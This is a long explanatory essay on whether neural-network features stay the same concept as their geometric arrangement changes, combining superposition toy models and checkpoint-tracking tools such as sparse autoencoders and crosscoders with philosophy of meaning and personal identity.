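The team then tested whether misalignment had caused the loss of accuracy. For each old task, they built a new reader by adding the current vectors of its important features, weighted by their original importance. If the features had only moved away from their readers, this should have restored accuracy. It did so for the first task, which appeared to share features with the second, but helped the others only marginally. The team concluded that fading was the main cause.

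This conclusion is plausible but not certain. A reader built from five approximately identified features is not the best one possible, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is gone. Fading also matters less if a feature overlaps little with others, because a longer reader could then compensate for a shorter vector. When the team repeated the experiment with one output layer for all ten classes, the vectors shrank less sharply and overlap seemed to matter more. They describe their results as preliminary.

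The most important features for the first task raise a different problem for the causal-role criterion. Many of them seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass, and kept responding to the same backgrounds throughout training. But their relationship to the correct answers changed from task to task. If every effect counts, a feature that first helps the network recognize trucks and later helps it recognize airplanes has become a different concept. It seems more natural to say that the network now uses the same concept of asphalt for a different purpose.

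### The same distances but different behavior

If features rotate together but the parts of the network that read them don't change to match, the distances between the network's responses stay the same while its behavior changes. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, found a case of this in OLMo-1B, a small language model. They trained the model to label 32 numbered objects "red" or "blue", then trained it on a second set of labels for the same objects.

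During one update on the second set, the model's loss on 16 test objects from the first set rose from 0.086 to 0.376, and accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers used the other 16 objects to calculate the rotation that brought an early layer's activity closest to what it had been before the update. When they applied this rotation to the test objects and left the rest of the model alone, the loss fell to 0.110 and accuracy returned to 100%.

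Laakso and Cottrell's test would find no difference between the rotated and unrotated states, but the model got all the answers right in one and half of them in the other. Random rotations had almost no effect, so the particular direction mattered. On average, the rotation didn't even bring the responses closer to their earlier positions.

However, this was the strongest result from several attempts. The same procedure applied one update earlier made the loss worse, and its effects elsewhere in OLMo-1B and in another model, Pythia, were smaller, inconsistent or absent. The result shows that geometry and behavior can change separately, but not how often they do.

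Ruscio and colleagues also found that a model can retain a distinction while losing the ability to express it. They trained three language models to classify text by sentiment and then to classify news by topic. In all 18 runs, the models ended up giving less probability to the answer words for sentiment, but in 16 of them, their preference for the correct word over the incorrect one grew stronger.

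In three Pythia runs where the two tasks used different answer words, the model stopped giving sentiment answers, and its accuracy on sentiment fell from between 84% and 88% to zero. Between the two sentiment words, it still ranked the correct one higher 63%, 78% and 81% of the time, so sentiment still affected how it ranked them.

Whether a feature keeps its causal role when its arrangement changes depends on the later parts of the network that read it. The feature can keep the same effects if those parts adapt along with it, but it loses some of those effects if they lag, at least until further training realigns them with the feature. A long lag is unlikely when a network trains on all its tasks together, because the loss penalizes any lag at once, but much more likely when the network stops training on the old task.

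If the feature itself has not faded or merged with others during such a gap, it is better to say that the network still represents the property but temporarily can't use it. A person who briefly can't recall a word still has the concept it expresses, and it would be similarly odd to say that the network's concept stops existing during the gap and returns when someone retrains the reader.

### Meaning as a role

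The causal-role criterion closely resembles a philosophical theory of meaning called conceptual-role semantics. The theory holds that the meaning of a representation is its role in an agent's perception, thought and decision-making (Ned Block, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, 1997). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives a simplified example in which having the concept *vixen* means being prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal.

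According to Block, a thought's role includes what it would have caused in other circumstances as well as what it actually causes. Interventions on a network measure effects of this kind. Block's theory also allows for learning without definitions. Physics students learn "force" and "mass" together by using them to solve problems, and neither term can be defined without the rest of the physical theory. A network's features similarly acquire their roles together as training adjusts the weights.

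Proponents disagree about whether a role includes relations to the outside world. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth exactly like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical composition. The word plays the same role inside the heads of people on both planets, but it refers to different substances. Some philosophers responded by dividing meaning into an internal role and a separate link to the world. Gilbert Harman instead counted a thought's relations to the things it is about as part of its role.

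The toy model gives us a reason to include that link, whichever way we do it. If five equally common and equally important features form a regular pentagon, they all have the same internal role, and feature 3 differs from feature 4 only in that x_3 causes one and x_4 causes the other. A criterion that ignored the inputs would count all five as the same concept.

### If every connection counts

The best-known objection to conceptual-role semantics is that it leads to holism, an objection Fodor and Lepore also raised against Churchland. They argued that if there is no principled way to separate the inferences that fix a word's meaning from the rest, any new belief changes the meanings of all our words. Block (1998) explains in *Holism* that this makes it hard to understand how anyone could change their mind, because the claim they reject would not mean the same as the claim they used to accept.

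Interference creates the same problem for features. Row i of WᵀW lists feature i's effects on all the readings before the bias and the ReLU, so in the toy model a strict causal-role criterion is the direction-based criterion in another form. Under this criterion, all four old features become new concepts when a fifth feature joins a square.

We then couldn't say that the pentagon represents the old features less accurately than the square did, because it wouldn't represent them at all. Separate readers don't solve this problem, because the relevant table then records each reader's response to each feature, and a fifth feature that shares the same two dimensions still changes the table.

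### Counting only some of the connections

One reply is that only some connections fix a concept's meaning. For "and", these might be the inferences from two statements to their conjunction and from the conjunction to each statement. Block lists several proposals for other concepts. The connections might be those that are true by virtue of meaning, those a thinker finds immediately compelling, or those that explain the rest of the concept's use.

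The last proposal suits the toy model well. The loss rewards the connection from x_3 to the third output, which is why training keeps an arrow for feature 3. The loss penalizes feature 3's false effects on other outputs, which remain only because removing them would raise the total loss. We can therefore treat the first connection as part of the concept and the others as side effects. On this view, a feature that moves into a pentagon keeps its concept if the connection to its own output still works well enough.

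But interference can be useful. In Prieto and colleagues' word-compression network, for example, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". Training favors that connection, so the rule would seem to make it part of what the "Christmas" feature means. Block discusses a similar case in which someone who thinks rattling snakes are especially dangerous infers danger from "this is a rattling snake". He points out that a theory can exclude this inference if it counts only some inferences. We could likewise treat December as evidence for Christmas rather than part of its meaning, but we would need a criterion other than whether training favors the connection.

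In the toy model, each output has a fixed target, which gives us that reason, but the internal features of a language model have no such target. A researcher could break their connections one at a time and measure which matter most to the model's predictions, but that importance is not the same as meaning. For example, the asphalt feature might matter a great deal for recognizing trucks without meaning *truck*.

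The philosopher Eric Lormand tried to avoid the choice by giving each symbol many meanings, so that some could survive when others changed. Margolis and Laurence replied that the separate meanings would be unstable for much the same reason as a single one. The pentagon gives their reply some support, because a feature that moves into it from its own dimension has different effects on all five readings, including its own, so none of its old connections stays exactly the same.

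### Counting roles as more or less similar

Block suggests that similar enough meanings may be all we need to compare people's thoughts and to understand how they reason and change their minds. This proposal faces the same objections as similarity between positions in a space, since a chain of small changes can still lead to a completely different role. According to *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, appeals to similarity have not been entirely successful.

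We can at least measure how similar two causal roles are. One way is to add feature 1 at full strength in each arrangement and list the changes in all five outputs. With dedicated dimensions, the list is always 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The cosine between this list and the pentagon's is 1 if the changes are in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are orthogonal.

Adding feature 1 when no other feature is present changes the pentagon's outputs by 1.09, 0.14, 0, 0 and 0.14, and the cosine is 0.98. If feature 3 is already present at full strength, adding feature 1 changes them by 0, 0.42, −1.09, −0.14 and 0, and the cosine is 0. The addition removes feature 3 from the output and strengthens a false reading of feature 2, but doesn't change the output for feature 1.

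The two roles are therefore almost identical in one situation and completely different in another. Like R², an overall similarity score would depend on how often each situation occurs. Treating similarity as a matter of degree avoids the conclusion that every reconfiguration destroys a concept, but it requires deciding which situations count and how much weight to give each.

### Describing roles at a coarser level

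We could also describe roles in less detail, so that small changes in interference make no difference. Causal abstraction makes this precise by requiring the simpler description to predict the effects of interventions. For example, suppose each of the five features is either on or off, and we count a feature as reported if its output is above 0.5. We can then ask which simpler model describes the network correctly.

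When each feature has its own dimension, the right model has five separate yes-or-no variables, one per feature, and we can copy any of them from one run into another without disturbing the rest. In the form of abstraction that Geiger and colleagues' first circuit illustrates, each variable in the simpler model has its own non-overlapping set of units in the network. The pentagon has only two hidden dimensions, too few to provide separate sets for five features, so it can't support this model.

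The pentagon supports a simpler model with one variable that has six possible values, one for each feature and one for "none". If we copy both hidden coordinates from a run with feature 3 into a run with feature 1, the network outputs feature 3, as the simpler model predicts. The five features, which the network could previously represent in any combination, have become alternatives, and it can reliably represent only one at a time.

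This describes the change more clearly than a list of angles does. Each feature still has its own cause and its own effect when it occurs alone, but it can't combine freely with the others.

How much detail a description should include depends on its purpose. Williams and colleagues argue against looking for a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and point out that biologists study mechanisms at many levels without treating the lowest as the most real. Someone can use the same description before and after the move into the pentagon to predict the network's outputs for single features, but not to control the network by adding features to its hidden layer, because adding feature 1 may now erase feature 3.

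## When does a change of arrangement change what is represented?

A feature that moves into a pentagon is still represented by a vector, and the network still recovers it fairly accurately when it occurs alone. Other changes of arrangement also change which properties the network represents. It may lose a property, merge two into one, or use the corners of a polygon to represent a different kind of thing.

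### A feature disappears

The simplest case is Elhage and colleagues' pentagon of five feature arrows. When they slightly changed how often one feature occurred, the pentagon only stretched. The other arrows lay farther from that feature's arrow if it was more common than the rest, and closer if it was slightly rarer. When they made the feature rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, with the fifth arrow at zero. This collapse is a first-order phase change, like the one between two features sharing a dimension.

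We can estimate where the change happens for data with exactly one active feature per input. In the pentagon that Chen and colleagues analyzed, each active feature adds an average squared error of about 0.016, including the false readings of its neighbors. Two opposite pairs recover four features perfectly but have an average squared error of 1/3 when the fifth is active. If the fifth feature occurs r times as often as each of the others, the pentagon's total error is proportional to 0.016 × (4 + r) and the pairs' total error to r/3. The pairs are therefore better when r is below about 0.2. If the pentagon could change shape to fit the new frequencies, it would remain better down to a somewhat lower r.

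The network does not represent the rare feature by any of the three criteria. The feature's arrow has length zero, so it has no direction, and its row of WᵀW contains only zeros. Changing the feature's input affects neither its own output nor anything else in the network. If the features are independent, no decoder can do better than guessing the feature's average value.

The criteria disagree about the other four features, which go from 2/5 of a dimension to 1/2. The features have changed by the direction-based criterion, because the angles between them are different. They are the same by the functional criterion, and more accurate than before, at least when they occur alone. They also have fewer false effects on one another, so they have changed by the causal-role criterion only if we count every side effect.

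These networks were trained separately, so the team did not observe a feature disappearing from any one of them. But a feature can also fade within one network, as happened to the features that lost capacity when a network learned new tasks.

### Two features merge

Suppose features a and b are always active together, but their values vary independently between 0 and 1. We can describe the pair equally well by a scaled sum and a scaled difference:

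s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

Since a² + b² = s² + d², this loses nothing. When the pair is active, s² averages 7/12 and d² averages 1/12. A network with room for one number therefore does best to keep the sum, which loses 1/12. Keeping a and always outputting 0 for b would lose 1/3.

Toy networks do this too. Elhage and colleagues found that three such pairs, which formed a hexagon at high sparsity, gradually collapsed into their sums as sparsity fell. On very dense data, the result was equivalent to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most and discards the rest.

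The hexagon keeps a and b distinct even though their arrows are only 60 degrees apart. If no other pair is active, the hidden layer holds a point in the wedge between the two arrows, and its position determines both values. As the angle between the arrows shrinks, a readout vector that responds to a but not to b must get longer, which amplifies any noise in the layer. Compared with arrows at right angles, the noise variance in the readout is 1.3 times as large at 60 degrees and 33 times as large at 10 degrees, and at 0 degrees no such vector exists.

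After the merger, the network outputs (a + b)/2 for both features. Because a and b are statistically interchangeable, no decoder can make a better estimate of either. The score for each is

R² = (1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is the correlation between a and b. This is 0.87 for a pair that is active on 5% of inputs, and 0.8 for one that is active on half of them. Yet R² for the difference a − b is zero. With a tolerance of 20%, both features would count as recovered even though the network can't tell them apart. To detect a merger, we have to test the difference as well as each feature.

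Features can overlap without merging. In the word-compression network that Prieto and colleagues trained, no two months had vectors at right angles, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

On all three criteria, neither a nor b survives the merger intact. The angle between their arrows has fallen from 60 degrees to zero, each output mixes both values, and adding a to the hidden layer now has exactly the same effects as adding b. However, by the same criteria, the merged feature is as good a match for a as for b. For example, if the two arrows meet halfway, each has moved 30 degrees, so matching by closest direction produces a tie.

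### The same polygon with different contents

In the cases so far, each arrow stood for one or more of the input features. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) found polygons whose corners stood for individual training examples instead.

They used the same kind of toy model, with 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions, but limited the number of training examples. Each feature was active 0.1% of the time, so an example typically contained about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length 1.

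When the training set was small, the feature vectors were scattered irregularly, but the training examples' hidden-layer vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. Henighan and colleagues extended the definition of feature dimensionality to examples by using these hidden-layer vectors in place of the feature vectors. With T examples, each had a dimensionality of 2/T, as expected for a regular polygon.

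The sparsity of the data helps explain this. Two examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so a few examples behave like a few features that never occur together. Five such examples are easier to store in two dimensions than 10,000 features.

When the training set was large, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. The training examples again formed a pentagon, because most contained no more than one of these five features. At intermediate sizes, the arrangement was hard to interpret, and performance on new inputs got worse before it improved.

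Five training examples would thus form a pentagon with 2/5 of a dimension each, and so would five general features. (In practice the general features got somewhat less, because thousands of tiny arrows still pointed partly along their directions.) Laakso and Cottrell's test, which compares only the distances between corners, would find no difference between the two pentagons. But moving the hidden layer to a corner of the first makes the network output an entire example, with about ten features at once, while moving it to a corner of the second makes the network output one feature.

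The functional and causal-role criteria therefore count this as a change in content. The direction-based criterion agrees if we compare the vectors of the numbered features, since five of them now stand out from the scatter, but not if we compare only the shapes. We can't learn from a distance test what its points represent, and here the experimenter would already have chosen different kinds of points in the two networks.

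A single pentagon can contain both general features and an individual example. In an experiment published as a comment on the paper, Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000. The network stored the repeated example in place of the fifth general feature, alongside the other four. Repeating the example only two or three times did not have this effect.

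Jermyn also found that networks switched to general features once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training set, at least when there were two hidden dimensions. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change this number. This suggests that a feature must appear in several combinations before a network can separate it from the examples that contain it.

Henighan and colleagues chose their data to make the contrast as sharp as possible, and they expected their account of memorization to be too simple for larger networks. They also trained a separate network for each size of training set, so they didn't observe a single network switch from representing examples to representing features. Still, their result shows that the shape of an arrangement doesn't determine what it represents.

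Two networks can represent the same kind of thing with the same shape but have its corners assigned differently. This happened when Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on independent inputs.

### Why merging and splitting are a problem for identity

Mergers are a problem for the idea that a later concept must be identical to exactly one earlier concept. If a and b are both the same concept as the merged feature, they must be the same concept as each other, but they were distinct in the hexagon. We could say only one survived, but nothing about the merged feature favors either.

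Splitting causes the same problem in reverse, and it can happen within a single training run. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three hidden dimensions on two sets of three correlated features. The network first learned a linear solution resembling principal component analysis, then moved to a better nonlinear one. They compare this to earlier experiments in which the vectors for related items started together and then split. The final arrangement was an octahedron, with features from different sets at opposite ends of each axis. Features that the network had treated similarly became separate, and each could be considered the continuation of the earlier shared representation.

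Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, discusses a similar problem about people. He considers a person whose brain is divided, with each half transplanted into a new body. Both of the resulting people have the original person's character and apparent memories. If only one transplant had succeeded, most of us would say that the person had survived, and it is hard to see how the success of the second could mean that the person had died. But identity is one-to-one, so one person can't be identical to two different people. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is a different relation, which one person can have to more than one later person.

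The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes two ways to preserve identity in such cases. One is to say that two people shared a body until the operation. We could similarly say that a merged feature was always two concepts that shared an arrow. The toy model makes this seem plausible, because a and b have different input numbers throughout. However, Parfit objects in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that this view counts an ordinary single person as two only because of what will happen later. The same objection applies to a feature that splits, because nothing inside the network distinguishes a from b before the split.

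The other way is to say that a person survives only if exactly one later person continues their mental life, so a person who divides does not survive. For features, this would mean that an undivided concept survives if it later narrows to a, but ceases to exist if b also gets a direction. Yet giving b a direction at right angles to a's need not change how the network handles a.

Parfit also imagines two people fusing into one, which is even closer to merging features. The new person keeps their compatible traits, while incompatible traits of equal strength cancel out. If one person hates red hair and the other loves it, the new person is indifferent to it. When features a and b merge, their sum likewise remains and their difference cancels. Parfit argues that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so what matters in survival can come in degrees. For features,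 we can ask how much of a and b remains without deciding whether the merged feature is identical to either.

### Testing whether the old features can be recovered

We can measure how much of an old feature remains by trying to recover its value from the new hidden layer with a decoder and calculating R². The result depends on the decoder, the inputs and the standard of comparison.

If even the best possible decoder can't recover a feature's value, the information is gone, but the network doesn't necessarily use every value that a decoder can recover. Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer may also use a feature without reconstructing its value to the chosen tolerance, so a mediocre decoding score doesn't show that the feature is unused.

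The choice of inputs can make a network seem to represent features separately when it doesn't. Suppose a network has memorized five examples that together contain about fifty features. On those examples, a decoder could recover all fifty perfectly just by identifying the example. To find out whether the network represents any of them separately, we need new inputs in which a feature appears without the features that accompanied it in the memorized examples.

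Prieto and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their word-compression network. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² was above 0.5 on ordinary passages but near zero when the word was the only one in the input. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the network recovered the word better than it did from the word alone. Much of the score must therefore come from information in the surrounding words.

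One remedy is to compare the decoder with the best guess from the other features, rather than with the feature's average value. Suppose again that a and b are always active together. We can then tell from b whether a is active, but when it is, its value still has a variance of 1/12. The merged feature reduces the expected squared error to 1/24, which is half of what b leaves unexplained. The score is therefore 0.5 however sparse the pair is, which is more realistic than 0.87.

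A network that stores five features in two dimensions will always confuse some inputs, because there are at least three independent ways to change the features without changing the hidden layer. The important question is how often these confusions affect the features we are testing. When the features form a pentagon, a confusion requires several of them to be active, which is rare in sparse data. After a and b merge, the network loses the difference between them almost every time the pair is active.

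It also helps to test recovery in both directions. After a network splits a merged feature, adding the two new readings still gives the old sum, but the earlier network could not have recovered the two values from that sum. The table applies this test to each kind of change, ignoring the small errors that a new arrangement introduces.

| Change | Can we recover the earlier features from the later layer? | Can we recover the later features from the earlier layer? |
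|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement only | Yes | Yes |
| Loss | All but the lost feature | Yes |
| Merger | Only the sum | Yes |
| Splitting | Yes | Only the sum |
| Examples replaced by general features | No | No |

The last row depends on testing with new inputs. Recovering the examples fails because only about 0.5% of them contain any of the five general features, so the later network can hardly distinguish most of them from one another.

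We can compare scores on one scale when the changes involve the same input features. If features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, a feature with its own dimension has an R² of 1. The network's own readout scores 0.97 for a feature in an opposite pair, about 0.89 for one in the pentagon that Chen and colleagues analyzed, 0.5 after a merger and 0 after a loss. A feature that moves into a pentagon is therefore much closer to one that keeps its own dimension than to one that has merged with another.

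## Which criterion do the tools for tracking features apply?

In the toy model, the experimenter knows the value of every feature on every input, but in a trained language or vision model, researchers have only the hidden layer's activations. They must first estimate what the features are, then decide which feature at one checkpoint corresponds to which at the next. Any method for matching features this way relies on a criterion for when a feature is still the same concept, even if its designers didn't intend to propose one.

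The usual way to estimate features is to train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the hidden layer of the first. It turns the hidden layer h into a longer list of numbers z, then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as ReLU. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping most entries of z at zero. Researchers call each entry of z a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. The autoencoder has to do the toy model's task in reverse and recover the features from a few crowded dimensions. If five features formed a pentagon in the layer, a successful autoencoder would have five latents whose directions pointed to the corners.

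The latents, however, come in no fixed order. Column W_3 always corresponded to x_3, but latent 3 of an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint has no particular connection to latent 3 of an autoencoder trained on the next.

### Two scores for a vision transformer

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) scored every possible match in two ways. They trained a small vision transformer with 12 layers of 192 dimensions for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then trained autoencoders with 960 latents at many combinations of layer and epoch.

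The first score uses the autoencoder from one layer and epoch, unchanged, at another. The test images are ranked by how strongly they activate a given latent in each of the two places, and the score is the correlation between the rankings. This tests whether the feature can still be read from the old direction. The second score uses a separate autoencoder trained at the other layer and epoch, and is the highest rank correlation between the original latent and any of the new ones. This is a functional test, because the new latent can have any direction as long as the same images activate it.

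A feature that scores low with the fixed autoencoder may still exist. Järve and colleagues point out that it may have shifted, rotated or split, so that the autoencoder no longer detects it. Rotation from layer to layer is common even within one finished network. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed the directions of 17 concepts through the layers of 29 language models. In 15.4% of the 493 cases, the direction at the start of the layers where the concept formed was nearly perpendicular to the direction at the end. Measurement error can't explain this, because two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data had an average cosine of 0.970.

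The second score has the opposite weakness. It can be low because one of the two autoencoders failed to learn the feature, even if the network still represents it. Järve and colleagues therefore keep the larger of the two scores, so a feature counts as the same if it passes either test.

Both tests are more lenient than the criteria they resemble. A rotation that halves the old reading can leave the ranking of the images the same. Ranks also carry little information about strength when a latent is usually inactive. Suppose two features are always active together, on 5% of images, but their strengths are independent. Their rank correlation is still 0.999, because almost all the images are tied at zero. The second score would hardly change if one of these features replaced the other. Järve and colleagues acknowledge that ties at zero can affect their measure and suggest trying other measures.

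The threshold for presence is also relative. A feature counts as present wherever its score is more than half of its best score at any other layer and epoch. A feature whose best score is 0.9 must exceed 0.45, while one whose best score is 0.2 must exceed only 0.1. This makes features with different typical scores comparable, but it means that any latent with a positive score somewhere else will count as persisting.

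With these definitions, they found that some features migrated, meaning that the layer where they were easiest to detect moved by more than one layer during training. Most migration happened early in training and went toward earlier layers. Where it was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. Migration toward deeper layers was rare and never involved more than about 4% of the features from any starting point. Features in deeper layers also settled sooner than those in earlier layers. The pattern was broadly similar on a second, smaller set of photographs, though the team recommends repeating the study with other random seeds and architectures.

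When a feature migrates, a different layer comes to represent it most clearly. This changes how the network represents the feature more than moving into a pentagonal arrangement does. The migrated feature counts as the same one only because it responds to the same images.

### Passing the numbers on

Researchers can avoid having to match latents between autoencoders if each autoencoder inherits its numbering from the one before. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on an early checkpoint of Pythia-410M, a small language model, then initialized the next checkpoint's autoencoder with its weights, and so on through the rest of training. The hidden layer changes only slightly at each training step if the learning rate is small enough, so each latent should stay close to its predecessor.

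Here continuity links each checkpoint to the next, and the results show why it isn't enough. The team examined 256 latents by reading the text that activated each one most strongly. Some latents responded to the same word throughout, while others kept the same index number but switched from one word to another or to a broader concept.

Conversely, Xu and colleagues also found that many latents kept drifting in direction after their meaning had settled, and that their directions stabilized only late in training. The team could recognize this as drift rather than a series of new features only because they judged meaning by the inputs.

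### One code for every checkpoint

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that works on several checkpoints at once. The study of forgetting on Split CIFAR-10 also used one. If a^c(x) is the hidden layer's activity at checkpoint c on input x, the crosscoder calculates

f(x) = σ(Σ_c W_enc^c a^c(x) + b_enc)

â^c(x) = W_dec^c f(x) + b_dec^c

All the checkpoints share one list of latents, f(x), but each has its own decoder. A latent can therefore have a different direction at every checkpoint while still responding to the same inputs. If the feature is missing from a checkpoint, the penalty on active latents shrinks the latent's decoder vector there toward zero, so the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present.

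The crosscoder's design imposes the functional criterion instead of testing it. A latent can grow, shrink or rotate, but it can't gradually come to respond to different inputs. If a feature in the network does that, the crosscoder can only represent the change as one latent fading while another appears.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes crosscoders trained on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 latents for the smaller model. Three latents responded to long passages of repeated text, but each was present in a different period of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one latent for this concept, yet the total number of such latents across training rose with the size of the crosscoder. Whether the network counted as having one lasting concept or several successive ones therefore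 depended on how many latents the researchers allowed.

Such splitting was rare. Most features that formed during training remained present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Their directions changed sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to where they had been, and then rotated more slowly. Under a strict criterion based on direction, hardly any feature would count as the same one before and after that step.

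But the sharp turn is weaker evidence than it seems that lasting features change direction. Most of these features only began to form around step 1,000. Before that, their decoder vectors were very short, and the direction of a barely present feature may mean little. The slower rotation afterward is better evidence because the features were clearly present by then.

A shared code can also hide a loss of information. Suppose a network gives each of five features its own dimension at one checkpoint and arranges them in a pentagon at a later one. The later layer alone can't distinguish features 1 and 3 at full strength from a weaker feature 2. But the crosscoder takes both layers as input, so it can detect features 1 and 3 in the earlier layer and use their new directions to reconstruct the later layer perfectly. Its code would show both features at both checkpoints, even though nothing in the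 later network could recover them. Similarly, if two features merged, the crosscoder could keep separate latents for them, and the only sign of the merger would be that their decoder directions had become parallel.

To detect such losses, researchers have to test each checkpoint separately. Ge and colleagues did a version of this by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from one checkpoint's activity whether a given latent was active. The probes made fewer errors for latents with longer decoder vectors (the average correlation between length and error was −0.87), so decoder length is a reasonable guide to whether a checkpoint represents a feature. However, the probes test only whether a feature is active, not its value, and an average over ordinary text could miss rare confusions between features.

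### The same latent with a different causal role

Because a crosscoder holds a latent's inputs fixed, researchers can test separately whether its effects change. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) did this in *Crosscoding Through Time* for Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, language models with about a billion parameters each. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on groups of two or three checkpoints, then measured how much each latent helped the model choose a verb that agreed with its subject.

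The measure starts from the effect of setting a latent to zero. If this makes the wrong verb more likely relative to the right one, the latent was helping. The latent's relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is the size of the effect there divided by the total across all three checkpoints, so the three values add up to 1. The table shows some results for Pythia, with checkpoints labeled by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model had trained on.

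| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "Man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The latent for "man" mattered early, had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens, and mattered again at the end. By a strict causal-role criterion, the concept disappeared and came back. It seems more plausible that the model kept a way of recognizing the word but used it for this task only at some points in training.

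Latents for particular words or word endings generally became less important to the task, while latents for broader grammatical categories became more important. This continued after the model's accuracy had leveled off. The shares don't measure the absolute size of an effect, and Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each latent individually. They caution that this method doesn't strictly guarantee a causal relationship, and that it would be easy to mistake latents for stable, humanlike concepts.

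### A dictionary for the readers

The tools described so far track the directions in which a network writes features. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the directions used to read them. A language model's unembedding matrix has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with the final hidden layer gives the token's score as the next word. The team built a sparse dictionary for these rows, with the same structure as a crosscoder but with weights as input instead of activity. Each token has the same code at every checkpoint, while each dictionary feature is a direction that a group of tokens shares and that can change between checkpoints.

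The tokens partly fill the role of the input numbers in the toy model, because the row for "are" belongs to "are" at every checkpoint and doesn't need to be matched. But the dictionary features still have no identifiers of their own, and their persistence again comes from the shared code.

He and colleagues fitted dictionaries to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and of OLMo-2-7B. The dictionaries explained between 81% and 92% of the variance in the rows, and a typical row used 1% to 2% of the features. In all three Pythia models, the rows reorganized most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. OLMo-2 showed a similar peak early in training, but the team couldn't distinguish it statistically from chance.

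The choice of checkpoints also affects what the dictionary shows. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. Without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

The parts of the model that read the features developed later than the features themselves. By training step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's hidden layer could classify the subject of a simple sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance accuracy. Applying the functional criterion with a probe would therefore date the model's representation of grammatical number earlier than would requiring the feature to affect the output correctly.

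In Pythia-1B, the team also applied the readers from the end of training to hidden layers from step 1,000. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from 80% to 92.5%. But when they first rotated the final readers together to line up with the step-1,000 readers as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57%. The rotation didn't change the angles between the readers, so accuracy depended on how the readers lined up with the features in the hidden layer.

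### When only the autoencoder changes

Whenever a method trains a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, the autoencoders can find different features even if the network hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that researchers should treat the features as a useful way of dividing up the model's activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

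Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a feature as found again if another autoencoder had a latent within about 46 degrees of it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Researchers applying the same rule to two checkpoints could expect about a quarter of the features to go missing even if the network hadn't changed between them.

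The average combines two distinct groups: many features that reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller number that reappeared in almost none. The unstable features responded mostly to things like punctuation and word fragments, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. A comparison of checkpoints is therefore most likely to correctly follow the features that matter most to the model.

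Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions varied from seed to seed but together covered much the same part of the hidden layer. In the pentagon example, an autoencoder might reliably find the plane that the five features share but place its latents at different angles within it each time. Someone comparing directions would then count new concepts in every run, even though only the autoencoder's way of dividing the plane had changed.

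Crosscoders avoid the need to match separate autoencoders, but a second crosscoder could divide the activity differently, even if the first one's latents are easy to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers fixed an autoencoder's directions at random and trained only the rest. Its latents scored 0.87 on a test of how well a description in words predicts their activity, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Ge and colleagues argue that their crosscoder doesn't combine unrelated features, partly because its latents are easy to interpret. The result with random directions makes that argument less convincing, although the autoencoder with random directions did markedly worse in a test of control over a known mechanism in a language model.

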